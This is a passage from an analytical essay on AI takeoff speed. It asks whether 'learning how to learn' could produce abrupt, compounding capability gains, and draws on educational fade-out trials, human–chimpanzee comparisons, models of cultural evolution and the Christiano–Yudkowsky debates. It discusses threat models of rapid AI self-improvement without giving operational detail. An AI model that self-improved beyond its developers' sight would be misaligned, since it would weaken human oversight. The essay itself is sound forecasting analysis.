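where g₁ and g₂ measure how much each ability helps the other, and b₁ and b₂ measure how much each slows its own growth. Differences between people keep growing only if g₁g₂ is greater than b₁b₂. From the published estimates, b₁b₂ is at least five times as large as g₁g₂, so differences in these two abilities should shrink over time rather than compound. The calculation overstates the braking somewhat, because people who were lucky on the first test usually do less well on the second, and because high scorers had little room to improve.

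The feedback also seems to weaken with age. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (2019) found that vocabulary predicted later gains in reasoning more strongly in younger children (coefficients of 0.33 and 0.45) than in older ones (0.20). In *Mutualistic coupling of vocabulary and non‐verbal reasoning in children* (2022), the coefficients for children aged 7 to 13 ranged from 0.13 to 0.28. If learning became self-reinforcing in the late teens, as a step between 12 and 19 would suggest, we might expect the feedback to strengthen over those years. But these results cover only vocabulary and reasoning, not the skill of choosing what to study.

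### What happens when extra help ends

Educational researchers have often run the kind of test suggested earlier. They give a random group of children extra teaching for a limited time, then test them again months or years later. If a small advantage compounds, these children should move further ahead of the others after the extra teaching ends.

Learners who get ahead through an educational programme usually lose most of their lead. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) examined 87 randomised trials that taught many different skills, and found that the effects of most programmes faded. *Timing Matters* (2025) cites a meta-analysis in which 45% of the initial gain in cognitive skills remained after six to twelve months, and 18% after one to two years. *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* (Hart,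 Bailey and colleagues) found that programmes with larger initial effects tended to lose more of them.

This is the strongest human evidence against the idea that early advantages naturally compound, because children were chosen at random to receive help. In studies that only follow good and bad readers, a gap could grow because of differences in family income or schooling, or shrink because the tests were too easy. Random assignment rules out most of these explanations.

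But fade-out depends partly on what happens at school afterwards. *On the mechanisms of fadeout* analysed 42 studies with 677 effect sizes and found support for the idea that the other children catch up. If a child learns fractions a year early but then sits through the normal lessons on fractions, her classmates will soon catch up. Gloor's copies have no such lessons, and a copy that learned something early could immediately use it to learn something harder. Some programmes also improve people's lives as adults after their effect on test scores has faded, so the tests may miss lasting benefits.

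#### Learning how to learn

Lessons on how to study should test Gloor's idea better than lessons on fractions, because a good study method ought to help with every later subject. If the benefits of such lessons compound, the programmes that taught them should stand out in follow-ups years later. Yet Watts and colleagues found that the main features of the programmes explained only a small part of why some effects lasted longer than others. This is some evidence against a teachable skill with large and growing benefits, although a trial can detect such a skill only if its lessons succeed in teaching it.

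Studies give mixed results on whether knowing one subject speeds up learning another. Kievit and colleagues found a modest benefit between vocabulary and reasoning. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025) analysed over 612,000 student interactions with an online chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students better prepared in mathematics started out knowing more about the mathematical topics in chemistry, but learned them at almost the same rate as everyone else.

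That finding weakens the simplest version of compounding, in which knowing more about anything helps you learn everything else faster. It has less bearing on Gloor's version, which depends on judgment. A student can know a lot of mathematics without knowing which chemistry book to read, and she doesn't need to make that choice in an online course.

### When learners choose for themselves

Nearly all of this research has the same limitation. In the studies of learning rates, experts or AI had already divided the subject into small skills, and a program supplied the questions, gave immediate feedback and offered hints, so the students only had to practise. If people differ mainly in how well they find good material and notice when they are wasting their time, such software would make them look alike by doing both for them.

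So the similar learning rates barely weaken the central part of Gloor's argument. However, the fade-out of extra help and the lack of clearly widening gaps in reading are evidence against compounding in ordinary schooling. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if children could follow their own plans for years, but they put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a small advantage in ability is enough by itself to cause compounding.

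A direct test would have to let people choose what they study, like the library test proposed earlier for AI models. Researchers could recruit several hundred people aged 12 to 19 and first score their judgment of documents in the same way as in that test. A randomly chosen half would receive a good curriculum in a series of unfamiliar subjects. The other half would have the same amount of time and a large library of both excellent and terrible material. After each subject, the researchers would record how many hours each person needed to reach a fixed standard. Measuring hours would avoid the problem of unequal test points, and varying the order of the subjects would keep differences in difficulty from distorting the results.

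If judgment compounds, people who start with slightly better judgment should need fewer and fewer hours relative to the others, mainly in the group with the library. If there is a threshold, that group should also split into people who keep getting faster and people who level off, with few in between. Differences in motivation or home life could also cause such a split. To test for this, the researchers could tutor randomly chosen members of the library group in judgment for a few months, then see whether they keep improving or lose their lead, as children in most educational trials do.

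Such a study might run for five or ten years, which is long enough to reveal a strong effect but not one that takes centuries to build up.

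## Humans, chimpanzees and the accumulation of culture

Extra teaching seldom gives a child a lead that keeps growing, but some difference between humans and other apes did produce such a lead. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor only a few million years ago, recently in evolutionary terms, and a human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Yet humans have built cities and nuclear power plants, while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. People who expect a sudden takeoff often argue from this precedent that a fairly small change to an AI might have vast effects, as a fairly small change to an ape did.

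Gloor thinks the crucial change was in learning. A modern engineer differs from a chimpanzee partly because of innate abilities and partly because she has learned from thousands of years of other people's discoveries. Gloor had a vague impression that some gradualists overlook this when they compare early humans with chimpanzees, though he exempted Christiano and AI Impacts.

Early humans had the inborn difference from chimpanzees but had inherited very little culture. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich note in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of species with no cultural learning. People 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, and they made stone tools. If humans crossed a threshold in learning, their technology then advanced little for most of their history. That looks more like growth that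 starts barely above its threshold than like an explosion, although 100,000 years is still a very short time in evolution.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano answered the argument from chimpanzees in his 2018 essay. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines his answer in detail and calls it the changing selection pressures argument. Evolution favours whatever helps an animal leave descendants. A chimpanzee's success at this depends very little on the abilities that people use to do science or design technology. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at science and technology but that evolution did not select for.

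Evolution also does not select for skills because they will matter many generations later. It acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on their knowledge, even if the group gains a great deal. Once circumstances changed and these skills became advantageous, they could improve very quickly, because evolution had done little to improve them until then. Developers are always trying to make AI useful, so Christiano expected its usefulness to rise much more steadily.

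AI Impacts made the same objection and concluded from it that if someone had selected for human-like success from the start, they could probably have produced a somewhat less capable version of a human with a chimpanzee-sized brain. It also doubted that individual humans are vastly more intelligent than apes. Much of the difference may be between groups, because human groups can share each member's discoveries through language.

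Comparisons with children give this doubt some support. In tests that Esther Herrmann and colleagues published in 2007, chimpanzees did about as well as two-and-a-half-year-old children on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far worse at learning from a demonstration. This partly fits Gloor's argument, because the largest gap was in a kind of learning, but learning from other people is different from judging what is worth learning.

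Yudkowsky, in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), thought the reply about selection left the main fact unexplained. Building the first nuclear plant required physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no ancestor had needed, yet humans did it with brains that evolution had selected for tasks such as chipping flint and outwitting rivals. Because natural selection can add only a modest number of genes in a few million years, he concluded that there must be places among the possible designs for a mind where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability".

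He accepted that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim directly for general ability, but he saw no reason to assume it would be smooth. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but less than 10% of humans' effect on the world. He asked where to find the primate that can learn to drive with only ten times as many accidents as a person.

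*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* argues that because evolution searches in small steps, a sudden large gain in capability means that some small changes must have large effects. AI training also moves in small steps, so it might come across such a change too. A commenter defending Christiano replied that evolution had hardly selected for general intelligence until recently, so the rapid gain may just show how fast steady improvement can be. The two sides disagree about paths that evolution did not take, which fossils and genes do not record.

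### Whether apes were easy to improve

Ngo broke Christiano's argument into two claims. One is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The other is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. He gave the first a 50% chance and the second 30%, and called these figures very rough.

In the discussion below the essay, Ngo explained that by a simple change he meant one that perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for culture could produce. If such a change would have been enough to make culture useful, then an easy improvement was available that evolution had not produced. If not, culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human, and AI developers could see the same abrupt rise in usefulness however carefully they looked for a more gradual path.

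Ngo considered three explanations for the lack of advanced culture in other species and estimated how likely each was to be the most important. He gave 40% to culture not being very useful without nearly human abilities, 45% to evolution not having selected for it directly, and 15% to culture being too complex for such animals to acquire. Only the second explanation fits Christiano's argument well, and Ngo had a doubt about it. Chimpanzees behave altruistically, so evolution can sometimes favour acts that benefit others, and it is odd that it did not favour teaching if teaching would have been even more useful.

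One reader pointed out that Ngo's figures, taken at face value, gave an 85% chance that at least one of Christiano's two claims was false, yet Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo replied that he became less confident that he was asking the right question the further he went into the argument.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that Ngo wrote as if evolution had been trying to produce culture and had overlooked an easy way to do it. Shah compared evolution to a student who spends years on physics, then needs abstract algebra for a problem in relativity and learns it far faster than a beginner would. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but only because the student had been working on physics, and a graph of their skill at physics would show no jump. Shah also asked whether a single monkey with a slight talent for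 culture would have more children than other monkeys. If not, evolution was not selecting for culture, whereas AI developers do select for usefulness.

Ngo answered that culture eventually helps a species reproduce, so one can equally well say that evolution was selecting for the right goal, but badly. He proposed a cleaner test, in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected those monkeys to improve much more continuously than our ancestors did, while Ngo was slightly inclined to disagree.

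Ngo and Shah also disagreed about whether human oversights make big jumps more likely. Ngo argued that computing power keeps growing while researchers overlook an idea, so the idea may have a much larger effect when someone finally tries it. His example was AI researchers' dismissal of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the networks' limits. Shah thought it strange to expect bigger jumps from less capable researchers, since the jump to nuclear weapons came from a deep new understanding of physics. Ngo agreed that people have to be clever enough to make the discovery, but expected them to spend long periods looking in the wrong place first.

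Ngo's essay also contains an idea directly relevant to Gloor's hypothesis, that developers may be unable to specify the ability they want and may instead train AI on whatever is easiest to measure. Scoring models only on the questions they can answer today selects for snapshot intelligence. Learning potential could then be as neglected in AI as culture was in apes, even though every developer wants useful systems. But developers could easily think of scoring how much a model improves over weeks of work, and the neglect would end as soon as they began to do so.

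### How an on/off ability could evolve

Gloor saw a problem with his own account. Evolution normally builds complicated abilities in stages, each of which helps a little. If knowing how to learn is either on or off, the earlier stages should be useless, and evolution should never have produced the ability. He agreed that it makes sense to be suspicious of any theory in which general intelligence jumped radically in our species.

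His tentative answer combines culture with the Baldwin effect, in which what animals learn during their lives changes which genes natural selection favours. Suppose some animals learn a useful trick with great effort. Those born with brains that make the trick slightly easier to learn will learn it sooner and have more offspring. Over many generations, the population finds the trick easier and easier to learn, although no animal inherits what its parents learned.

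Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated this with a simple computer model in 1987. Each simulated animal has 20 switches and benefits only if all 20 are set correctly. There are about a million possible settings, and without learning, an animal with 19 correct switches does no better than one with none. But genes can leave some switches open, and the animal can then try random settings for them up to 1,000 times. An animal with ten open switches, and the other ten correct from birth, has about a 62% chance of finding the answer during its life. One with five open switches needs about 32 tries on average. With learning, each additional correct gene helps, so selection can gradually produce an all-or-nothing ability.

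Gloor tentatively suggested that the trick might be learning how to learn, with good habits as the attractor described earlier. He imagined that this attractor had a broad basin, so that many starting points lead to it. He borrowed the idea from Christiano, who had applied it to AI that accepts correction from people. A broad basin would make the evolutionary problem easier, because genes and upbringing would only have to place a child somewhere inside it, and the child could then reach good habits through learning.

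The Baldwin effect answers the objection that evolution could not have built an on/off ability, but it does so by adding stages between off and on. In Hinton and Nowlan's model, animals that find the answer late in life, or only if they are lucky, appear before animals that find it every time. If human learning evolved like this, many of our ancestors mastered the skill only partially or occasionally. The equivalent in AI would be a series of models that learned well on some runs and badly on others, which would give developers some warning.

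### Learning to learn in other primates

Learning to learn cannot be what separates people from other primates, because monkeys can do it too. In his 1949 paper *The Formation of Learning Sets*, the psychologist Harry Harlow described monkeys that had to choose between two objects, one of which always had food under it. After a number of tries, Harlow replaced both objects and the monkey had to start again. The first choice in each problem was a guess, but its result was all the monkey needed to choose correctly from then on, by staying with the first object if it had found food and switching if it had not.

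At first Harlow's monkeys needed many tries to learn each pair. After a few hundred problems, they were right on the second try almost every time. Someone who watched only the late problems would have seen sudden insight, but Harlow concluded that animals can learn insight gradually. So the skill of learning can improve gradually while the learning it makes possible becomes abrupt. The skill was narrow, though. Harlow also chose the problems and gave a clear reward for each right answer, so the monkeys never had to decide what was worth learning.

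Apes also learn from one another. *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information* describes chimpanzees and orangutans as species with their own cultures. In a 2024 study, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box of peanuts that opened only after a sequence of steps. None of the 66 animals worked it out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and over the next three months 14 others learned the method. The chimpanzees could therefore learn a method by watching others, even though none of them had invented it.

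Humans accumulate improvements far more than other animals do, so that each generation starts from the best that the last one achieved. Researchers call this the ratchet effect. Claimed examples in other species often fall short of the usual criteria, according to *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators*, but pigeons come close. When experienced pigeons fly with inexperienced ones, and the inexperienced ones later fly with others, their routes home become more direct from one generation to the next. The remaining difference may be that animals can refine a fixed solution to a problem, such as getting home, but their improvements do not open up new problems to solve, as *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* suggests.

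This evidence suggests that humans differ from other animals more by degree in several abilities than by having one ability that other animals lack. A difference of degree can still have abrupt results, and researchers have built several models of how culture might start to accumulate.

### Why cumulative culture is rare

In *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, Boyd and Richerson (1996) ask why so few species have cumulative culture if it is so useful. Many animals learn socially in a weak sense. For example, a young animal might spend time near older ones that strike stones together, then discover for itself how to make a sharp flake. If an unusually talented individual finds a better way, the improvement dies with it, because every learner starts from scratch. Improvements accumulate only when learners can copy the new method by watching.

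In the simpler of their two models, animals can acquire a skill worth D in survival and offspring. An animal learning alone succeeds with probability δ. An animal able to copy watches n members of the previous generation and acquires the skill if any of them has it. Otherwise it tries alone. In each generation there is a probability γ that the environment changes and makes the old skill useless. Learning alone costs C₁, copying costs C₂, and having a brain that can copy costs K whether or not the animal uses it. The ability to copy can spread when it is rare if

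(1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ)(1 − γ)[D(1 − δ) + C₁ − C₂] > K

The first factor is the chance that at least one of the animals being watched has the skill. If the skill is so hard that almost no animal learns it alone, this factor is close to zero. The ability to copy then cannot spread, however valuable the skill is, because there is almost never anyone to copy.

Invented numbers can illustrate the barrier. Let n be 10 and γ be 0.1, and suppose that learning the skill alone reduces fitness as much as copying it does. If one animal in ten can learn the skill alone, the ability to copy will spread as long as having it reduces fitness by less than 53% of what the skill adds. The limit falls to 8.5% if one in 100 can learn the skill alone, and to 0.9% if one in 1,000 can. In the last case, an ability that reduced fitness by 5% of what the skill adds would fail to spread.

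If every animal can already copy, however, a few inventors acquire the new skill after each change in the environment, several animals copy each of them, and nearly all have it within about four generations. Averaged over time, about 71% of the copiers would have the skill, compared with 0.1% of animals that learned alone. The benefit of being able to copy would easily outweigh its 5% penalty.

This is a true threshold, because a population with very few copiers stays that way, and so does a population full of them. But it depends on how many animals can copy, not on how well any one of them learns. It also answers Shah's question about the monkey fairly well. A lone monkey with a talent for copying would not have more children if the skills were the difficult ones that make culture most valuable, so evolution could fail to select for an ability that would have transformed the species.

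Humans somehow got past this barrier. Boyd and Richerson say the ability to copy may have been a by-product of something else, such as walking upright or complex vocal communication. Ngo cites the biologist Kevin Laland's suggestion that language began among relatives, where speakers and those who benefit share many genes. AI developers do not face the same barrier. They can pay to develop an ability before it is useful, and the first AI able to learn from culture will have plenty to copy in what people have already written.

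### Copying accurately

Copying also has to be accurate enough for skills to survive. In Lewis and Laland's models (*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, 2012), accuracy had the greatest influence on whether culture accumulated. Combining existing skills had less influence, modifying them had less still, and entirely new inventions seemed unimportant.

Ngo used this work to argue that the value of culture may rise abruptly. If each generation has a probability p of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for 1 / (1 − p) generations on average. That is 10 generations when p is 90%, 20 when it is 95%, and 100 when it is 99%. The average rises very steeply as copying nears perfection, but there is no threshold. A commenter added that skills differ in difficulty. Even if each skill suddenly became teachable at some level of ability, catching a fish would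 become teachable long before building a house, so the total number of skills might rise gradually.

A threshold appears if skills also produce new skills. Suppose a group keeps a fraction p of its skills in each generation, invents a fixed number a, and finds c new combinations for every skill it already has. If S is the number of skills in one generation, the next generation has

(p + c)S + a

With no combinations, the number of skills settles at a / (1 − p), which gives the same smooth curve as before. But if c is 0.04, the number settles only when p is below 0.96. At 90% accuracy the group ends up with about 17a skills, and at 95% with 100a. At 97% the number grows without limit. This is the earlier model of ideas that lead to more ideas, with p + c in place of R. Lewis and Laland's finding about combinations makes this process more plausible, although this equation is much simpler than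 their models.

Growth above this threshold can be slow. At 97% accuracy, the number of skills grows by 1% per generation, so it takes about 70 generations, or around 1,750 years, to double. That would fit the long period in which humans had modern brains but still used stone tools.

How much a species already learns socially can matter as much as how accurately it copies. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), populations that began with widespread social learning developed large brains and even more social learning under many different conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate. Populations that began with mostly individuals that learned alone, which the paper considers more realistic, needed nearly 100% accuracy. The paper cautions that these results may be exaggerated because its assumptions were deliberately unfavourable to social learning. *The evolution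 of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) suggests that accurate copying may need stricter conditions than ordinary social learning, which would explain why many animals learn from one another but few accumulate culture.

Separate inventions can also look like smooth progress in the overall record. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* points out that the efficiency of steam engines may seem to rise continuously, although it rose through separate inventions such as James Watt's condenser. Each of these inventions depended on earlier ones. Watt, for example, was improving an existing engine.

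### The size of the group

Joseph Henrich's 2004 model makes the number of learners the critical quantity. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most people do worse than their model, but a few happen to do better, and a larger group is more likely to contain someone who does much better. In its simplest form, the average level of skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(ln N + 0.577)

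where N is the number of learners, α measures how much people usually lose when they copy, and β measures how much their attempts vary. Skill rises if N is above a critical size and falls if it is below. If α is seven times β, the critical size is about 616 people.

The rate at which average skill changes passes smoothly through zero at that size. With 600 people, average skill falls by about 0.03β per generation, and with 630 it rises by about 0.02β, so two such groups would take a very long time to differ greatly in skill. The long-run threshold also disappears if harder skills are harder to copy, because α then rises with skill and each group's average skill eventually settles at a level that increases smoothly with the group's size.

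Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* describes a criticism that the model's result may depend on its distribution of skill, which makes exceptional performers fairly common, and on its assumption that people strongly tend to copy the very best. If people copied at random or followed social cues, a larger group might help much less.

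Experiments have given conflicting results on whether culture accumulates more readily in larger groups. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory studies, reports that it does, and that it also accumulates more readily in partly connected groups and when people can teach or talk. But when Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had successive groups of people make paper planes, the planes improved most in the smaller groups. Group size may matter only when members can find the best example and copy it.

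Henrich's model depends on knowing whom to copy, which is a simple form of the judgment that Gloor emphasised. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes that if people mainly copied the majority, an innovation would never spread, however useful it was. But this kind of judgment can be very easy. The review of laboratory studies found that people can accumulate improvements without understanding why they work, as long as they copy successful solutions. A hunter can see which arrow flies farthest, but it is much harder to tell which of two economic theories is better. Early human culture may therefore have grown without the skill that Gloor thinks AI lacks.

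### Whether AI has the same bottleneck

Pope accepts that human progress was abrupt but argues that AI lacks the conditions that made it so. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* compares the speed of learning in the brain with that of genetic evolution. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one adjustment to the genes. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Even if humans pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

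On this account, human brains had been improving for a long time and did not need a sudden improvement. The gains made little difference until people could pass on enough knowledge for it to accumulate. From then on, the results of an already powerful learning process were no longer lost.

Pope argues that AI developers do not waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training a single large model, instead of splitting it across millions of training runs for much smaller ones. They usually train each new model from scratch, but each takes far more computing power to train than the last. For example, if every model took four times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have taken only a third as much as the newest, so reusing that work perfectly would not make progress thousands of times faster.

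Critics have questioned both the biology and the inference from it. One pointed out that many animals already pass on what they learn through teaching and imitation, so an animal's death doesn't erase everything it learned. Pope replied that these channels carry a roughly fixed amount, so each generation gets the same head start, whereas human culture gives each generation a bigger one than the last. The critic thought this still implied a threshold that only humans had crossed, and didn't explain it. Language, for instance, may have suddenly let an existing channel carry far more, as a modem does for an old telephone line.

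In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the claim that a case stops being evidence once we understand its cause. By that standard, he argued, we would have to reject most comparisons with the past. Pope's inference is sound if lost learning was the whole cause and AI has no equivalent, but it is much weaker if either condition is uncertain.

Steven Byrnes (2025) gives a stronger reply in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He divides cultural progress into three parts: people produce and pass on ideas, select the good ones, and build on those without any fixed limit. He thinks Pope explains the first part well but leaves out the other two. AI may already have humanity's ideas and still lack the ability to discard bad ones and keep building on the rest. Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper.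 They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new data. Their sense of which ideas are promising also improves as they work.

This is very close to Gloor's hypothesis, and it involves a bottleneck that Pope's calculation does not cover. What a model learns in context disappears when the conversation ends, much as an animal's knowledge dies with it. Byrnes wrote that the models available in January 2025 could build on such learning only within the material they were currently processing, or when developers retrained them. If a system could keep and improve the best of what it learned across millions of conversations, it would gain something like what humans gained from culture.

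But Byrnes's argument identifies a missing ability without showing that it will arrive suddenly. Developers can save a model's notes, filter them and train on the best, and each of these methods can work badly at first and then improve. Pope accepted that AI that seeks out its own training data, which is nearly what Gloor described, could cause a fast takeoff. He expected it to be less abrupt than the human case because no comparable store of wasted learning would suddenly become available. He also expected such a system to need new experiments before it got far in an unfamiliar field. Byrnes disagreed, because some scientists learn much more than others from the same number of experiments, and published papers already contain a lot of useful data that has been poorly analysed.

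## The case that weaker learners come first

Pope's argument rests on how developers train AI, but Christiano's case for gradual progress is more general and would apply to almost any valuable technology. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build, so someone will normally build it first. If it is also nearly as useful, the world will already have changed a great deal by the time the better version arrives. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Christiano made this argument about extremely capable AI in 2018, reviving some points Hanson had made against Yudkowsky ten years earlier.

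If the argument holds for learning to learn, a series of poor learners should come before the good one. An early AI might need a person to approve every tenth book it reads. A later one should be able to educate itself from a library for a month before its bad ideas overwhelm its good ones, and only after that should one manage a year. Companies would pay for these weaker learners, because even a system that gets slightly better at a firm's work every week is useful. Rivals would copy them, so the first AI able to study usefully for a year would have to compete with thousands that could do so for eleven months.

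Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions come first but denies that they must be nearly as useful. In the 2021 exchange, he complained that much of Christiano's essay relied on an intuition that 95% of a technology should have at least 10% of its effect. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value, and which earlier paper had all but one of the ideas behind Bitcoin and launched a currency with 10% as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these did not fly at a fifth of its speed.

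Amazon and Bitcoin are poor guides to how useful a weaker AI would be, because the leader in their markets takes most of the business. A shop 90% as good as Amazon might still have gone bankrupt. An AI that is 90% as good at research as the best one can still do research, even if few people buy it.

The aeroplane is a better example for Yudkowsky, but Christiano replied that the first ones were not worth much. They had to improve a great deal before they mattered, and an industry grew around them as they improved. He thinks their low value also explains why so few people had been working on them. Soares suggested that the two sides disagree about whether AI has already had its equivalent of the Wright brothers' flight. Gradualists think it was AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, and that everything since has been the slow work of making the invention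 valuable. Yudkowsky expects that large insights are still missing.

Yudkowsky said AlphaGo added very little to earlier AI technology and yet broke the trend in how well computers played Go. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a 2021 transcript, the researcher Carl Shulman replied that DeepMind had enormously increased spending on Go software. Shulman had bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol, largely for that reason. So the trend did break, but someone who tracked spending as well as playing strength could have predicted it.

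The earlier arithmetic about long plans gives a stronger reason to doubt that a slightly worse learner is nearly as useful. A learner that gets 99% of its steps right has almost no chance of finishing a 1,000-step plan. A gradualist can answer that it still finishes 37% of its 100-step plans, and that its developers can sell this ability while they reduce its errors. For most commercial work, 100 steps of study may be worth nearly as much as 1,000. That is much less likely for discoveries that take years of connected thought, the kind Gloor asked of his copies.

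### Learners that are universal but slow

Gloor's missing ingredient resembles what Christiano calls universality. A universal AI would learn on its own and, given enough time, reach any level of ability. In 2018 Christiano thought that people could already build such systems if they tried, but didn't because universality wasn't important to performance and the systems would be really slow. He said his reasons for thinking this were too complicated to explain in that piece, and that his main case didn't depend on them.

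In 2021 he thought that five person-years of engineering would be enough to set GPT-3 improving itself, but that it might then need billions of years to improve meaningfully, even with a billion copies and hardware that never broke down. Most of its progress would come from trial and error that used a great deal of computation. After that, he expected each improvement to come faster than the one before. Ngo found the claim "really wild" and thought there was a large gap between a model that sometimes has a new idea and one that can keep improving itself with increasing returns.

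For Christiano, the important threshold is the point at which an AI contributes more to its own improvement than the rest of civilisation does. Suppose an AI working alone would need a billion years to double its ability, and that human researchers halve this time every year. After 27 years the AI would still need more than seven years, and three years later it would need about one. If people could double its ability in a year on their own, then three years before the AI caught up with them it would already be contributing about a seventh as much as they were, so it would not go from useless to powerful overnight.

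Christiano gives a similar account of human evolution, though less confidently. He thinks our ancestors were clever enough to take off over a few hundred thousand years, which is roughly how long evolution needed to improve their brains noticeably. If they had been slower, a cleverer species descended from them would have taken off first. On this account, humans did not need a new kind of learning to take off when they did.

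This contradicts Gloor's idea that good habits are an attractor. In the earlier model with two stable outcomes, a learner below the threshold gets worse as it studies, so a billion years of study would make GPT-3 more confused. Christiano's version avoids this by relying on trial and error. A system with terrible judgment can still keep the one change in a million that makes a program run better, as long as something outside the system tests each change.

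A commenter on Pope's essay conceded that human-like learning from 10 trillion tokens would cause an extremely fast takeoff if it arrived all at once, but expected weak versions to come first. In the commenter's view, a sudden arrival would require developers to run short of training text and then fail for years to find any way for models to teach themselves. Someone would then have to discover a method that worked really well before anyone discovered one that worked fairly well. By then, the commenter supposed, there might be enough spare computing power to scale the method up a hundredfold quickly.

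The commenter saw no special reason to expect a sudden jump from learning to learn, since one could tell the same story about any other part of AI. Weak forms of self-teaching also seemed possible already. For example, a model that practised proving theorems might improve without any clear limit, though much more slowly than a human mathematician. The commenter guessed that self-teaching would need less than 100 times as much computing power as ordinary training, and perhaps only about five times.

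An opponent in the same discussion replied that AlphaZero was one of the first working systems of its type and became superhuman within days. That is a good example of a very short gap between a working learner and a superhuman one. But AlphaGo had already beaten the best human Go players, so AlphaZero overtook an existing superhuman program in that game. AlphaZero also learned from games, where the rules always determine the result.

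### Whether developers would overlook it

The gradualist case is weakest where people have neglected an easy improvement. *Are there simple changes to chimps*, which asks how easily apes could have become good at building up culture, argues that what matters in that debate is whether AI developers would miss such simple changes.

Developers did overlook one mistake in how they balanced larger models against more training text, and they corrected it only in 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake made little difference until training runs became huge, and that researchers then found it fairly soon. Finding it was also expensive because it took a series of massive training runs. This fits Christiano's view well, since the neglect ended at about the time the mistake began to matter.

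A reader of Christiano's 2018 essay proposed a kind of improvement that could be much larger, because some methods slow down much faster than others as a problem grows. Suppose a poor learner compares each document with every other, which takes about n² comparisons for n documents, while a better learner sorts them using about n log₂ n. The better learner needs about a third as many comparisons for 10 documents, a hundredth as many for 1,000, and one fifty-thousandth as many for a million.

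Developers who tried the better method on small libraries would gain a little at first and more as their libraries grew, while those who first tried it on a million documents would get the whole gain at once. Christiano knew of no improvement of this kind with a large economic effect, and said that even one example would make him more sympathetic to a fast takeoff. The reader could offer only one unpublished example from a niche subject, and agreed that such gains are uncommon in problems that many people care about.

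So much depends on how many people are working on the problem. Another reader objected that Christiano's expectations change with how a field is defined. AI is a giant industry, but self-directed learning could be a neglected part of it, and a small company might get far ahead there. Commenters on *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* discussed DeepL, a small firm with far fewer researchers and much less computing power than Google. One of them found its translations noticeably better than Google's, but then checked published comparisons and found conflicting results. DeepL is therefore a good example of a small team keeping up with a large one, but not of a jump.

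### How often technology jumps

By its 2018 review, AI Impacts had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years, though it knew of several other likely cases. They included nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes. Only nuclear weapons seemed very important. AI Impacts used the same record to answer people who think intelligence depends on one simple algorithm that somebody could suddenly find, arguing that people have invented many simple things and few of them caused a large jump.

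The number of technologies found to have had a big discontinuity depends heavily on who is judging. A reader of the 2021 debate went through the histories of 50 technologies, from aviation to wind power, and judged that 12 (24%) had plausibly had one. Others disputed some of these cases. For instance, a critic pointed out that when the type of transistor on the list appeared in 1959, computing power per dollar kept growing at almost the same rate.

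Even 24% would not make a jump likely at the moment that matters for takeoff. Rohin Shah thought it a reasonable figure for a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history, but considered the chance of one in the case under discussion far lower. If a technology has a 24% chance of one big jump at some time in a century, and all years are equally likely, the chance that it falls in any particular five-year period is 1.2%. (Years are not equally likely in practice, because many of the proposed jumps came near the beginning of a technology.)

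Bensinger thought this sort of evidence should count for very little. Someone wondering whether a bookshop has a certain book does not reason that most shops sell no books. In the same way, he argued, people who know they are building something like a human mind should think about minds, not about telescopes and steam engines. He also imagined an alien telling people in 1800 that new physics would let them build bombs that could destroy cities. The power of those bombs would depend on the physics, and the history of boats and buildings would be almost no help in predicting it.

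Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubted that he could give a jump more than a 5% chance on the grounds that it depended on unknown facts about minds. He did not see how he could then avoid giving 5% to a huge number of start-ups that promise to transform their industries. Shah started at 5% and was willing to change it, but saw nothing in AI comparable to the new physics behind the atomic bomb.

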